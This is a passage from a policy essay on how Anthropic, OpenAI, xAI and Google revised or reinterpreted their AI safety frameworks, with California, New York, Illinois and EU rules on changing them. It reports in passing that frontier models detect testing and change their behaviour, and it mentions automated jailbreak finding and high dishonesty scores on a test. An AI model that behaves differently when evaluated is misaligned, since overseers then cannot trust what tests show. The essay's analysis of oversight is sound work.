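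Karnofsky expected Risk Reports to be more honest because no pause would depend on what they concluded. The one partial test so far came in the autumn of 2026, when METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks and compared them with the Risk Report the company had published in August. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR had also read the private version, but Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could say about the difference. The understatement may have come from caution about commercial secrets or from weak methods. Still, removing the threat of a pause was not enough by itself to produce a public report that METR considered accurate.

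The new arrangement has also had a success. One goal in Anthropic's Roadmap was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027. It reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after testing an automated system against several months of bug bounty results. Anthropic would not have had to stop anything if it had failed, so a company can apparently do difficult work to meet a goal even without a penalty for missing it. However, Anthropic chose a goal it considered achievable and judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

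### Whether anyone had relied on the promise

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared if-then commitments to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that a company tries out and improves. He wrote that companies would have to revise these commitments often, and that critics should watch how often they did so and whether they settled the questions they had left open. This was more than a year before version 3.0, so he did not invent the idea of a provisional policy to defend the 2026 revision.

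A reader could expect Anthropic to change its tests and safeguards many times without thinking that its pledge to pause when the safeguards fell short was provisional too. Some critics say Anthropic employees had told them to treat the policy as a firm commitment and to hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He has also said he has seen few specific examples of people making important plans because of the pledge.

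Mowshowitz thinks people did rely on the promise, and that breaking it made later cooperation harder, both among AI companies and between them and governments. He credits Anthropic for announcing beforehand that it would not keep the promise, since waiting until the pause was due would have given nobody time to adjust. He reads the new version as a plan that Anthropic can change whenever it likes, so its value depends on how much one trusts the company.

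If hardly anyone relied on the pledge, Anthropic did little harm by withdrawing it, but the pledge also cannot have done much to restrain rivals or reassure governments. The benefits Karnofsky describes were almost all inside the company, where a public goal could motivate staff even if outsiders ignored it. This makes his defence of the revision more consistent than it first appears. For the same reason, the old policy provides little evidence about what a pledge could achieve if rivals believed in it.

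Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding transparency. They worry less than some critics because they already thought a pause was unlikely.

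In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which by its own account would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the pledge openly and offered something else. They prefer the third option, provided Anthropic carries out the new measures well. Karnofsky also rejected using the exception. He expected that it would alarm nobody and that other developers would learn they could drop their commitments once they became inconvenient enough.

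But Anthropic could have kept more commitments than it did. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staff or spending for Anthropic's safety goals, and a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither would have forced Anthropic to pause while its rivals continued, so the argument against unilateral pauses doesn't justify omitting them.

### A threshold that Anthropic redefined and then apparently crossed

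Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic adjusted the definition in April and again in July. Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches both twice the rate Anthropic would expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly to the work. In that case, automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase, in a way that suggests progress will speed up further.

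In its July revision, Anthropic clarified that AI's contribution to research does not count toward the threshold if it only keeps progress at its previous pace. For example, AI tools might make research three times as productive while a chip shortage and increasingly difficult problems cancel out the gain. Progress would then be much faster than it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic excluded such cases because the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady trend might stay steady. The reasoning is sensible, but the decision also made the threshold harder to cross at a time when Anthropic's models were doing more and more of its research.

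In November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The central estimate is at Anthropic's threshold, and much of the range lies below it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless thought the threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic may have agreed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relays a claim that the company's stock-market filing changed from "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met" it by 10 November. If this second-hand claim is correct, it counts against the suspicion that Anthropic had redefined the threshold to avoid crossing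 it.

Crossing the threshold for automated AI research has different consequences under the old and new policies. Williams and Freund point out that the threshold in version 3.0 was the old policy's higher threshold for such research, one of the two that Karnofsky said would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must do ambitious security research, monitor its own AI development more closely, test its models' behaviour systematically and produce a Risk Report with outside review. It must delay only if one of the conditions about competitors also holds. This leaves Anthropic largely free to decide for itself at about the point where the old policy might have stopped it.

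### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. The company wanted to use the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, or how reliably a model acts on human intentions and values. If it is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. It is also keeping some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve.

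Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one, but this wait does not apply to safety and security work. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Employees can see for themselves what the company gives up by transferring staff, unlike what it gives up by postponing a date.

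The evidence suggests that Anthropic delayed the training at its own discretion. Whether any written rule required the delay depends mainly on the policy's clause about having a lead, which obliged Anthropic to wait if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. Amodei's estimate of how close together the American developers are hardly suggests that it had such evidence. He described the delay as a way to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and said that no specific incident or concern had caused it. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. That was before the filing reportedly said that the company had met the threshold.

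Karnofsky had written that no frontier company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of a policy like the old one. Anthropic did slow down somewhat after dropping its pledge, though apparently not because its policy required it. Amodei said in October that the company had also held back its Mythos model from February to June that year, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

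A few voluntary delays are weak evidence of what Anthropic will do when delay becomes very expensive. This delay was short, and products already in use stayed on the market. Tech Trenches notes that new versions of two Claude models had come out on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares closed nearly 16 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. A hard test of the company's discretion would be a year-long delay while a competitor took its customers, and Anthropic has not yet faced one.

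Outsiders also cannot compare the delay with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic is the only source for the original start date, and it will decide when its security is good enough to resume. Tech Trenches, a sceptical newsletter, accepts that there was some postponement, reasoning that a false statement in a stock-market filing carries legal risk. That confirms that Anthropic changed its plans, but not how much safer it became. The 14-day wait has a similar weakness because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

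The decision also could not influence rivals in advance, because no published rule required Anthropic to slow down in November and so no competitor could have relied on it to do so. If competitors now expect it to slow down again, the delay may have created a little of the credibility that a binding promise is supposed to provide. Amodei says he hopes to formalise these steps over time, but until then competitors can only guess how Anthropic will use its discretion.

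### Telling correction from loosening

The table gives a judgement on Anthropic's main revisions, based on the reasons offered and on what happened afterwards.

| Revision | Effect on the rule | Was it a warranted correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop fixed figures for testing (October 2024) | Less precise | Probably. Methods of testing were changing quickly |
| Widen the exception for rivals (October 2024) | Looser | Doubtful. It eased the promise without fixing a fault in any test |
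| Exclude sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security (May 2025) | Looser | Unclear. The reason was plausible, but the timing was convenient |
| Drop the pause pledge (February 2026) | Much looser | Partly. The next level looked unattainable, but Anthropic removed more than that required |
| Add Risk Reports and a Roadmap (February 2026) | Stricter on disclosure | Yes, though Anthropic still grades most of its own work |
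| Let the trust request outside reviews (April 2026) | Stricter | Yes |
| Redefine the threshold for AI research (July 2026) | Somewhat looser | Probably, if Anthropic did later say that it had met the threshold |
| Guarantee unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff (July 2026) | Looser | Unclear. It reduces the risk of leaks, but fewer people can object |

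How often a company revises its safety framework is a poor measure of whether the framework is improving. Karnofsky suggests tracking this, which would identify companies that never learn anything, but a company that weakened its commitments slightly every few months would also score well.

A company's argument for changing a safety rule is more credible if the company made it before the rule became hard to follow, or if the rule was no obstacle when it was changed. By this standard, the evidence on the pause pledge is mixed. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year, and he did not think that Anthropic's models already posed a high catastrophic risk. But he wanted the change made soon, partly because the last chance to make it might be near.

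An outsider can also ask whether the company removed only the faulty part of a rule. If nobody can meet a standard within two years, that is a good reason to change the standard or the date, but a weaker reason to let the company judge its own thresholds or to omit the less demanding commitments that Williams and Freund proposed. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, and the new policy does not explain why. The company may have had a good reason, but outsiders cannot assess a reason it did not publish.

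The best evidence comes from people who can see inside a company and lose nothing by disagreeing with it. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic came closest. METR does not take payment for its evaluations, and it reported an unwelcome finding, but Anthropic invited the review and decided what METR could publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what is accelerating the company's AI development could help others go faster. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised an analysis of whether Anthropic is meeting its own policy.

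### Permission to relax when a rival does

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its rivals. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

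OpenAI's trigger was easier for outsiders to check than the one in Anthropic's second version, because releases are public, whereas few people can tell whether a rival is about to cross a threshold. The public acknowledgement also makes it harder to relax a rule quietly. But OpenAI itself decides whether the other company's safeguards are comparable and whether the overall risk would rise.

Such clauses can reinforce one another. If a third developer releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards, two more careful companies might each lower their own requirements a little, and each could then cite the other as further evidence that conditions have changed. Each reduction may add little risk on its own, but together they could leave the public with much less protection. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective limits this process but sets no fixed minimum if the least careful developer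 keeps getting worse.

A joint commitment could in principle prevent a company from dropping its safety commitments on its own. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that month that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company can therefore stop complying without anyone's consent and without legal penalty, regardless of how the signatories might amend the text.

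Anthropic had made a related pledge earlier that month to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". By December, Mowshowitz judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise had "not entirely survived contact with reality". Evaluators had started work, but the companies were giving them less access than "employee-like" implied, partly to protect their intellectual property.

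## Ways of making a rule hard to change, and how they are bypassed

A public change log is the weakest common way to make a rule hard to change. The company promises to publish each new version of its safety framework and list what it changed. Its managers can still make any change they are willing to describe publicly. The log prevents them from quietly loosening the written rules, but it restrains the company only if somebody reads it and can make the company regret a bad change. A company can also bypass the log by changing its conduct without changing the framework's wording.

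### Locks inside a company

Requiring board approval means that a rule can't be changed unless the directors agree. This stops one executive from dropping a rule to meet a launch date, and it gives employees who object a second chance to be heard. It protects the rule much less when the whole company is under pressure. Shareholders may lose money in a long pause, and directors who answer to them will tend to be persuaded by the managers' reasons for avoiding one.

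Anthropic and OpenAI have each given some power to a body whose members are supposed to have different interests. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company, and under the design Anthropic published in 2023, they would eventually choose most of its directors. They resemble Rogoff's strict central banker, except that the board need only consult them about the safety framework. They could not have vetoed the removal of the pause pledge, so we cannot tell from its removal whether they agreed. They could later replace directors, but that is a slow and clumsy way to object to one clause. The 2023 design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This allows the company to repair a badly designed trust, but it gives investors the final say over the trust's powers.

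OpenAI's formal arrangement is stronger. Under terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company that builds the models and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can also stop a release, even if the company's framework would allow it. But when the restructuring closed, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and most of the foundation's wealth was its stake in the company.

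OpenAI's earlier history gives reason to doubt that such powers are effective. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The dispute was not about a safety rule, but a board that enforced a very costly one would need the cooperation of much the same staff and investors.

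### Laws that hold a company to its own text

A statute can penalize developers for breaking a safety framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish and follow a framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must explain in the framework how they update it and what triggers an update, and they must review it at least once a year.

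The act's only sentence on changes requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to publish the modified framework "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". The procedure is the same whether the developer tightens or loosens the framework, and it requires no advance notice or approval. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification", so the company first judges whether its own change counts. The 30 days presumably run from the change itself. If so, a company could loosen a safeguard on the first of the month, release a model under the looser rule on the second, and publish the change and its justification at the end of the month. Anthropic's own policy is stricter than the law on this point because it requires publication by the day a new version takes effect.

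The duty to give a justification has some force because the act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A company that lowered a safeguard to keep up with a rival, but claimed that new evidence had shown the safeguard to be useless, would risk a penalty unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But the company could lawfully justify the change by saying that its competitors do not use the safeguard, if that is true.

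The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company with a framework duty, that is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at a rate of nearly $20 billion a year, which makes the penalty equal to about 26 minutes of revenue. A company can avoid the penalty by revising its framework before it acts, so the law mainly catches companies that depart from their framework without changing it first. Before 2026, California had no law written to prevent this, so the law is a gain, though a limited one.

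Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, considers it arguably a strength that the law is not prescriptive. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but objects to having the regulated companies write them.

New York first tried a stronger rule. The State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, let developers write their own safety protocols but forbade them to deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in specified ways such as the use of a biological weapon. A developer could have revised its protocol as often as it liked, but no revision would have made an unreasonably dangerous release lawful. This was the kind of floor that Amador and colleagues studied.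 *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, favoured the RAISE Act's approach over California's because it would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect them.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which became law in March 2026, removed the floor. It repealed the original article and replaced it with a text close to California's, including the 30-day clause on modifications. New York still requires slightly more description, since a developer must explain "in detail" how it handles each subject. It also has a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. None of this limits how far a company may weaken its framework, although the department might use its rulemaking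 powers to ask for more.

Illinois copied the modification clause too, but added a yearly audit of developers' conduct. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to have a framework from January 2028 and to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they comply with the law's framework and transparency duties. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must describe any material deviation and the reason for it. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments to SB 53 that would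 have required yearly audits from 2030, but the final act does not require them.

The European Union's Code of Practice gives a regulator a larger role. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer that signs must send the EU's AI Office each updated framework within five business days and keep a log of how and why it changed. The developer may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria that it writes itself and must justify. The Code does not forbid a company to relax those criteria, but an official can ask why it did. The AI Act, which underlies the Code, allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

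| Law or code | When a company changes its framework | Limit on weakening | Check on conduct | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | None | No audit required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE as first signed | Publish the new text | No release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No audit required | $10 million, then $30 million |
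| New York, RAISE as amended | As in California | None | No audit required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | None | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Send the new text to the AI Office within five business days and log the reasons | Company must find the risks acceptable, by its own justified criteria | AI Office can request information and test models | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

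### How long a statute lasts

A legislature cannot make its AI law last just by forbidding later legislatures to repeal it. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the usual principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810): one legislature may repeal whatever an earlier one had the power to pass. If California's legislature added a clause to SB 53 requiring a two-thirds vote for any repeal, next year's legislature would have the same lawmaking power as this year's, so it could delete the clause by an ordinary majority and then repeal the rest. If the clause were binding, the first legislature to act would have more power than any elected later.

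A rule can bind a legislature only if it comes from a source above it. An amendment to the US Constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of three-quarters of the states, and courts will then refuse to apply ordinary laws that conflict with it. As an intermediate option, California voters can pass a statute by ballot, which the legislature cannot amend without another public vote unless the ballot measure allows it. If a rule is in a treaty, foreign governments can also object to a breach. A technical threshold locked in any of these ways would be safer from lobbying but could not be corrected quickly.

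Ordinary statutes are still somewhat hard to change, because repeal takes time and legislators must vote in public. How much protection this gives depends on when the pressure to change them arrives. The first RAISE Act had almost no protection. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed it in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, and she signed its replacement on 27 March 2026, fourteen weeks later. The first version was to take effect 90 days after signing, so it was in force for little more than a week, if at all.

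Hochul had agreed on the changes with legislators before she signed, so the revision was more the last stage of a bargain than a change of mind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The objection had some merit, since the act did not define an "unreasonable" risk. But legislators could have defined the term or let an agency do so, and they removed the prohibition instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that the maximum penalties also fell by 90%, which vagueness does not explain. The revision looks partly like a warranted correction, but it also loosened the act a good deal.

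The EU's AI Act is harder to amend than a New York statute, but legislators still postponed part of it. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, which is a fair reason for delay, although many companies had also lobbied for one. The same law also tightened the Act by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The postponed duties concern particular uses of AI, so the case is only indirect evidence about rules for frontier developers. It suggests that a duty is easiest to postpone before it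 applies, when few people have benefited from it and companies can still avoid the expense.

Congress can also pre-empt US state laws, overriding them with federal law without any vote in the state. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it pre-empts city and county rules in California on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. By Gallagher's account, the White House's March 2026 recommendations called for pre-emption but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification.

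In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a different exchange, in which Congress would adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then pre-empt the states. Khan's main worry about the plan, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is that pre-emption could come too early. Congress can override a state law with one sentence, but the replacement federal tests, definitions and auditors may take years to build, and neither system would work in the meantime. A safeguard would be easy to write, since Congress could make pre-emption begin only when the federal rules are operating.

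A federal law that pre-empts state AI laws need not lower the standard. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, whereas California counts it only if it causes death or injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, adds that a federal watchdog would report annually on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. As of July 2026 Congress had not acted, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described the three state laws as "essentially a national framework". Those laws had survived several attempts to displace them, though Congress could still override them with a single act.

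### Emptying a rule while its text stands

A company can also leave a rule's text alone and decide that it does not apply. This may be easier than changing a statute or framework, which leaves a public trace. Gallagher describes four recent cases, drawing on the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. These are a critic's interpretations, and the companies dispute some of them.

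OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and classified it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project interpreted OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at this level, in case the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI mentioned activating the associated safeguards in the introduction to its safety report, but conceded on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant these safeguards to apply only if a model could also act on its own over long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

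Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear. Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, its reading makes the safeguard depend on a capability nobody can reliably measure, so the safeguard may never come into force, however dangerous the model is. OpenAI could have treated the missing test as a reason to apply the safeguard. It could also have amended the clause before the release, so that people could criticize the new meaning while there was still time to act on the criticism.

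xAI's rule was much more precise. Its framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that it had designed the model for coding, so the threshold did not apply. Gallagher answers that a model which writes and runs code for a user arguably poses a greater risk of loss of control than one that only converses. The exemption also left coding tools with no honesty limit at all. xAI may have a point that a test built on conversation is of little use for judging a coding tool, but in that case it needed another test. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, which satisfies the rule but leaves outsiders unsure whether the model had become more honest in general or only on the test.

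In Google's case, the question was whether existing evaluations covered an updated model. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer before it answers. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When asked whether it had published any, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. It later said that it had carried out further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

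A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. That is plausible but unproven, since longer reasoning could explain some of the gap between the two scores. If Google did run further tests, its only fault may have been not publishing them. However, Google's first reply does not satisfy the wording of its own rule, which refers to performance and makes no exception for improvements to an old model. California's law does little to resolve such disputes, because it requires a report on each "substantially modified" model, but each company describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough.

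Anthropic did not need to reinterpret anything because it kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. So when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, it was changing a text it did not treat as its legal framework. The modification clause would have added little then, because Anthropic published its reasons at length anyway, but nothing in this arrangement would oblige the company to explain future changes.

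Gallagher gives replies from OpenAI, Google and xAI but none from Anthropic about the compliance framework. One defence is that SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that includes an ambitious goal takes on a legal risk that a less ambitious competitor avoids. Cukierman and colleagues found the same reluctance in governments choosing exchange-rate rules. If lawmakers want stronger promises in the binding document, they need to require them, since penalties alone encourage companies to promise less. California's ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer claims about its management of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could face a penalty if it said it was following its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy when it was not.

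### What a locked text can do when nobody checks conduct

Fixed wording lets outsiders compare a company's behaviour with its rules. Anyone could see that 71.9 is more than 50, and xAI had to offer an explanation. A precise rule is more useful here than a general one, as Kydland and Prescott would have expected, but only where the company publishes the measurement. Employees can also make the comparison. SB 53 protects staff who assess catastrophic risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. But staff have no violation to report if the framework requires nothing definite.

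Making a rule's text harder to change can even increase the expected loss if nobody checks the company's conduct. In the imaginary figures used earlier, where the rule has a 0.4 chance of being mistaken, the expected loss is 3.0 a year with no lock and 2.0 with a full, indiscriminate lock. Suppose now that the company can achieve a share b of its pressured changes by reinterpreting the rule, but makes warranted corrections openly, so the lock blocks them all. The expected loss under the lock is then 3b + 2 a year. This equals the loss with no lock when b is one-third, and rises to 3.5 when b is one-half.

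This result depends on honest and dishonest changes taking different routes. If half the warranted corrections were also made by reinterpretation, the loss would be 2.5 and the lock would still be worth having. This may happen in practice. If OpenAI's clause really was badly drafted, reading it narrowly was a quick way to correct it. But when companies make good and bad changes in the same informal way, outsiders lose the public explanation that would help them tell them apart.

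An auditor of the kind Illinois will require could have helped in some of these cases. At Google, an auditor with access to unredacted records could have established which model Deep Think was running on and what tests the company had done. At OpenAI and xAI, an auditor would have had to decide what the disputed rule meant and report any material departure from it, so the company would not have been the only judge of its own rule. But the audits are annual and might come months after a release. At Anthropic, an auditor would probably have found nothing wrong. Gallagher expects the company to comply with its compliance framework because it wrote the framework to be easy to satisfy. Khan raises the same problem with the audits in OpenAI's federal plan, which would test a company against its own framework.

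Checking conduct also becomes harder as models improve. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software to voluntary commitments by frontier developers. Sentencing software is hard to check because its workings are a trade secret, but a court could order the owner to reveal them. Recent frontier models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this. Rost alone rated the six cases and accepts that they cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. Even so, confirming that a company ran every test it promised does not show that the tests measured the danger.

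Failing a check must also have consequences. OpenAI's plan would have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan points out that the center could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. An agency too understaffed to finish in time would therefore not delay anyone. Anthropic's proposal of the same month would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. The company would then no longer have sole control over a release, and a mistake in the government's tests would do far more harm.

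## What a frozen rule costs when it is wrong or out of date

The earlier illustration used a single imaginary amount, E, for the harm of keeping a mistaken rule for a year. In practice this harm has several parts. The rule may stop catching the danger it was written for, or it may forbid things that are safe. People may put effort into satisfying its wording without improving safety, and the public may have to wait longer for benefits.

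A rule that is too strict gets more attention than one that is too lax. A company that loses sales to a pointless rule will complain and hire lobbyists, but when a rule misses a danger, people may not notice until something goes wrong. A rule that has become too lax can therefore last longer than one that has become too strict, even if nobody deliberately locked it.

### How a rule loses its target

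*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), traces many failures of technology law to proxies. For example, lawmakers want people to drive safely, but "drive safely" is hard to enforce, so they set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. The limit is overinclusive, because some driving above 55 is safe, and underinclusive, because some driving below it is dangerous. A little of each is acceptable in a rule that drivers can follow and the police can enforce, and the rule counts as misspecified only when it no longer serves its purpose.

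Rules that define their subject too narrowly leave gaps. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it was never legally in orbit. The two countries did not agree on a better definition until 1979. In 1992 Congress wrote detailed rules for digital music recorders, assuming people would copy music onto digital tape. The rules excluded computer hard drives, and in 1999 a court held that an early MP3 player fell outside the law.

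Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011, but defined them so broadly that the law also covered cars with automatic collision avoidance, which was already common. The legislature had to repeal and replace the law to avoid effectively banning most new models.

The American limits on exporting supercomputers are the closest precedent for AI. In 1991 the rules defined a supercomputer as any machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and the government raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85,000 million, more than 400 times the 1991 figure. By then buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could work. Officials had kept raising the limit, but they did not change what they measured until 2006.

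The article selects its cases to show how rules fail, so we can't use them to estimate how often technology rules fail. But they show that a rule can target the right problem when lawmakers write it and no longer do so a few years later.

### What 10^25 operations was meant to measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models above 10^26. President Trump revoked that order, but California's SB 53 uses the same figure.

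In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) explain why regulators chose this measure. Researchers had found that models' errors fall fairly predictably as training compute increases, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and the company that rents out the chips can check it. Large training runs are also expensive, so the threshold spares small companies. No test of a model's abilities had all these advantages.

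Both thresholds were close to the amount of computation used to train the largest models of the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25. The EU's threshold was therefore just below the best models, and the American one was above all of them.

Since then developers have found several ways to get more ability from the same amount of training. One is to let a model reason for longer when it answers a question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two uses of computing power:

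effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of run-time compute.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so multiplying the compute used on an answer by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by five. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. A model trained with 10^24 operations is well below both thresholds. With 10,000 times the usual run-time compute, it would perform like a model trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 10^26.8, operations, which is above both. It would need about 700 times the usual run-time compute to match a model trained with 10^26 operations.

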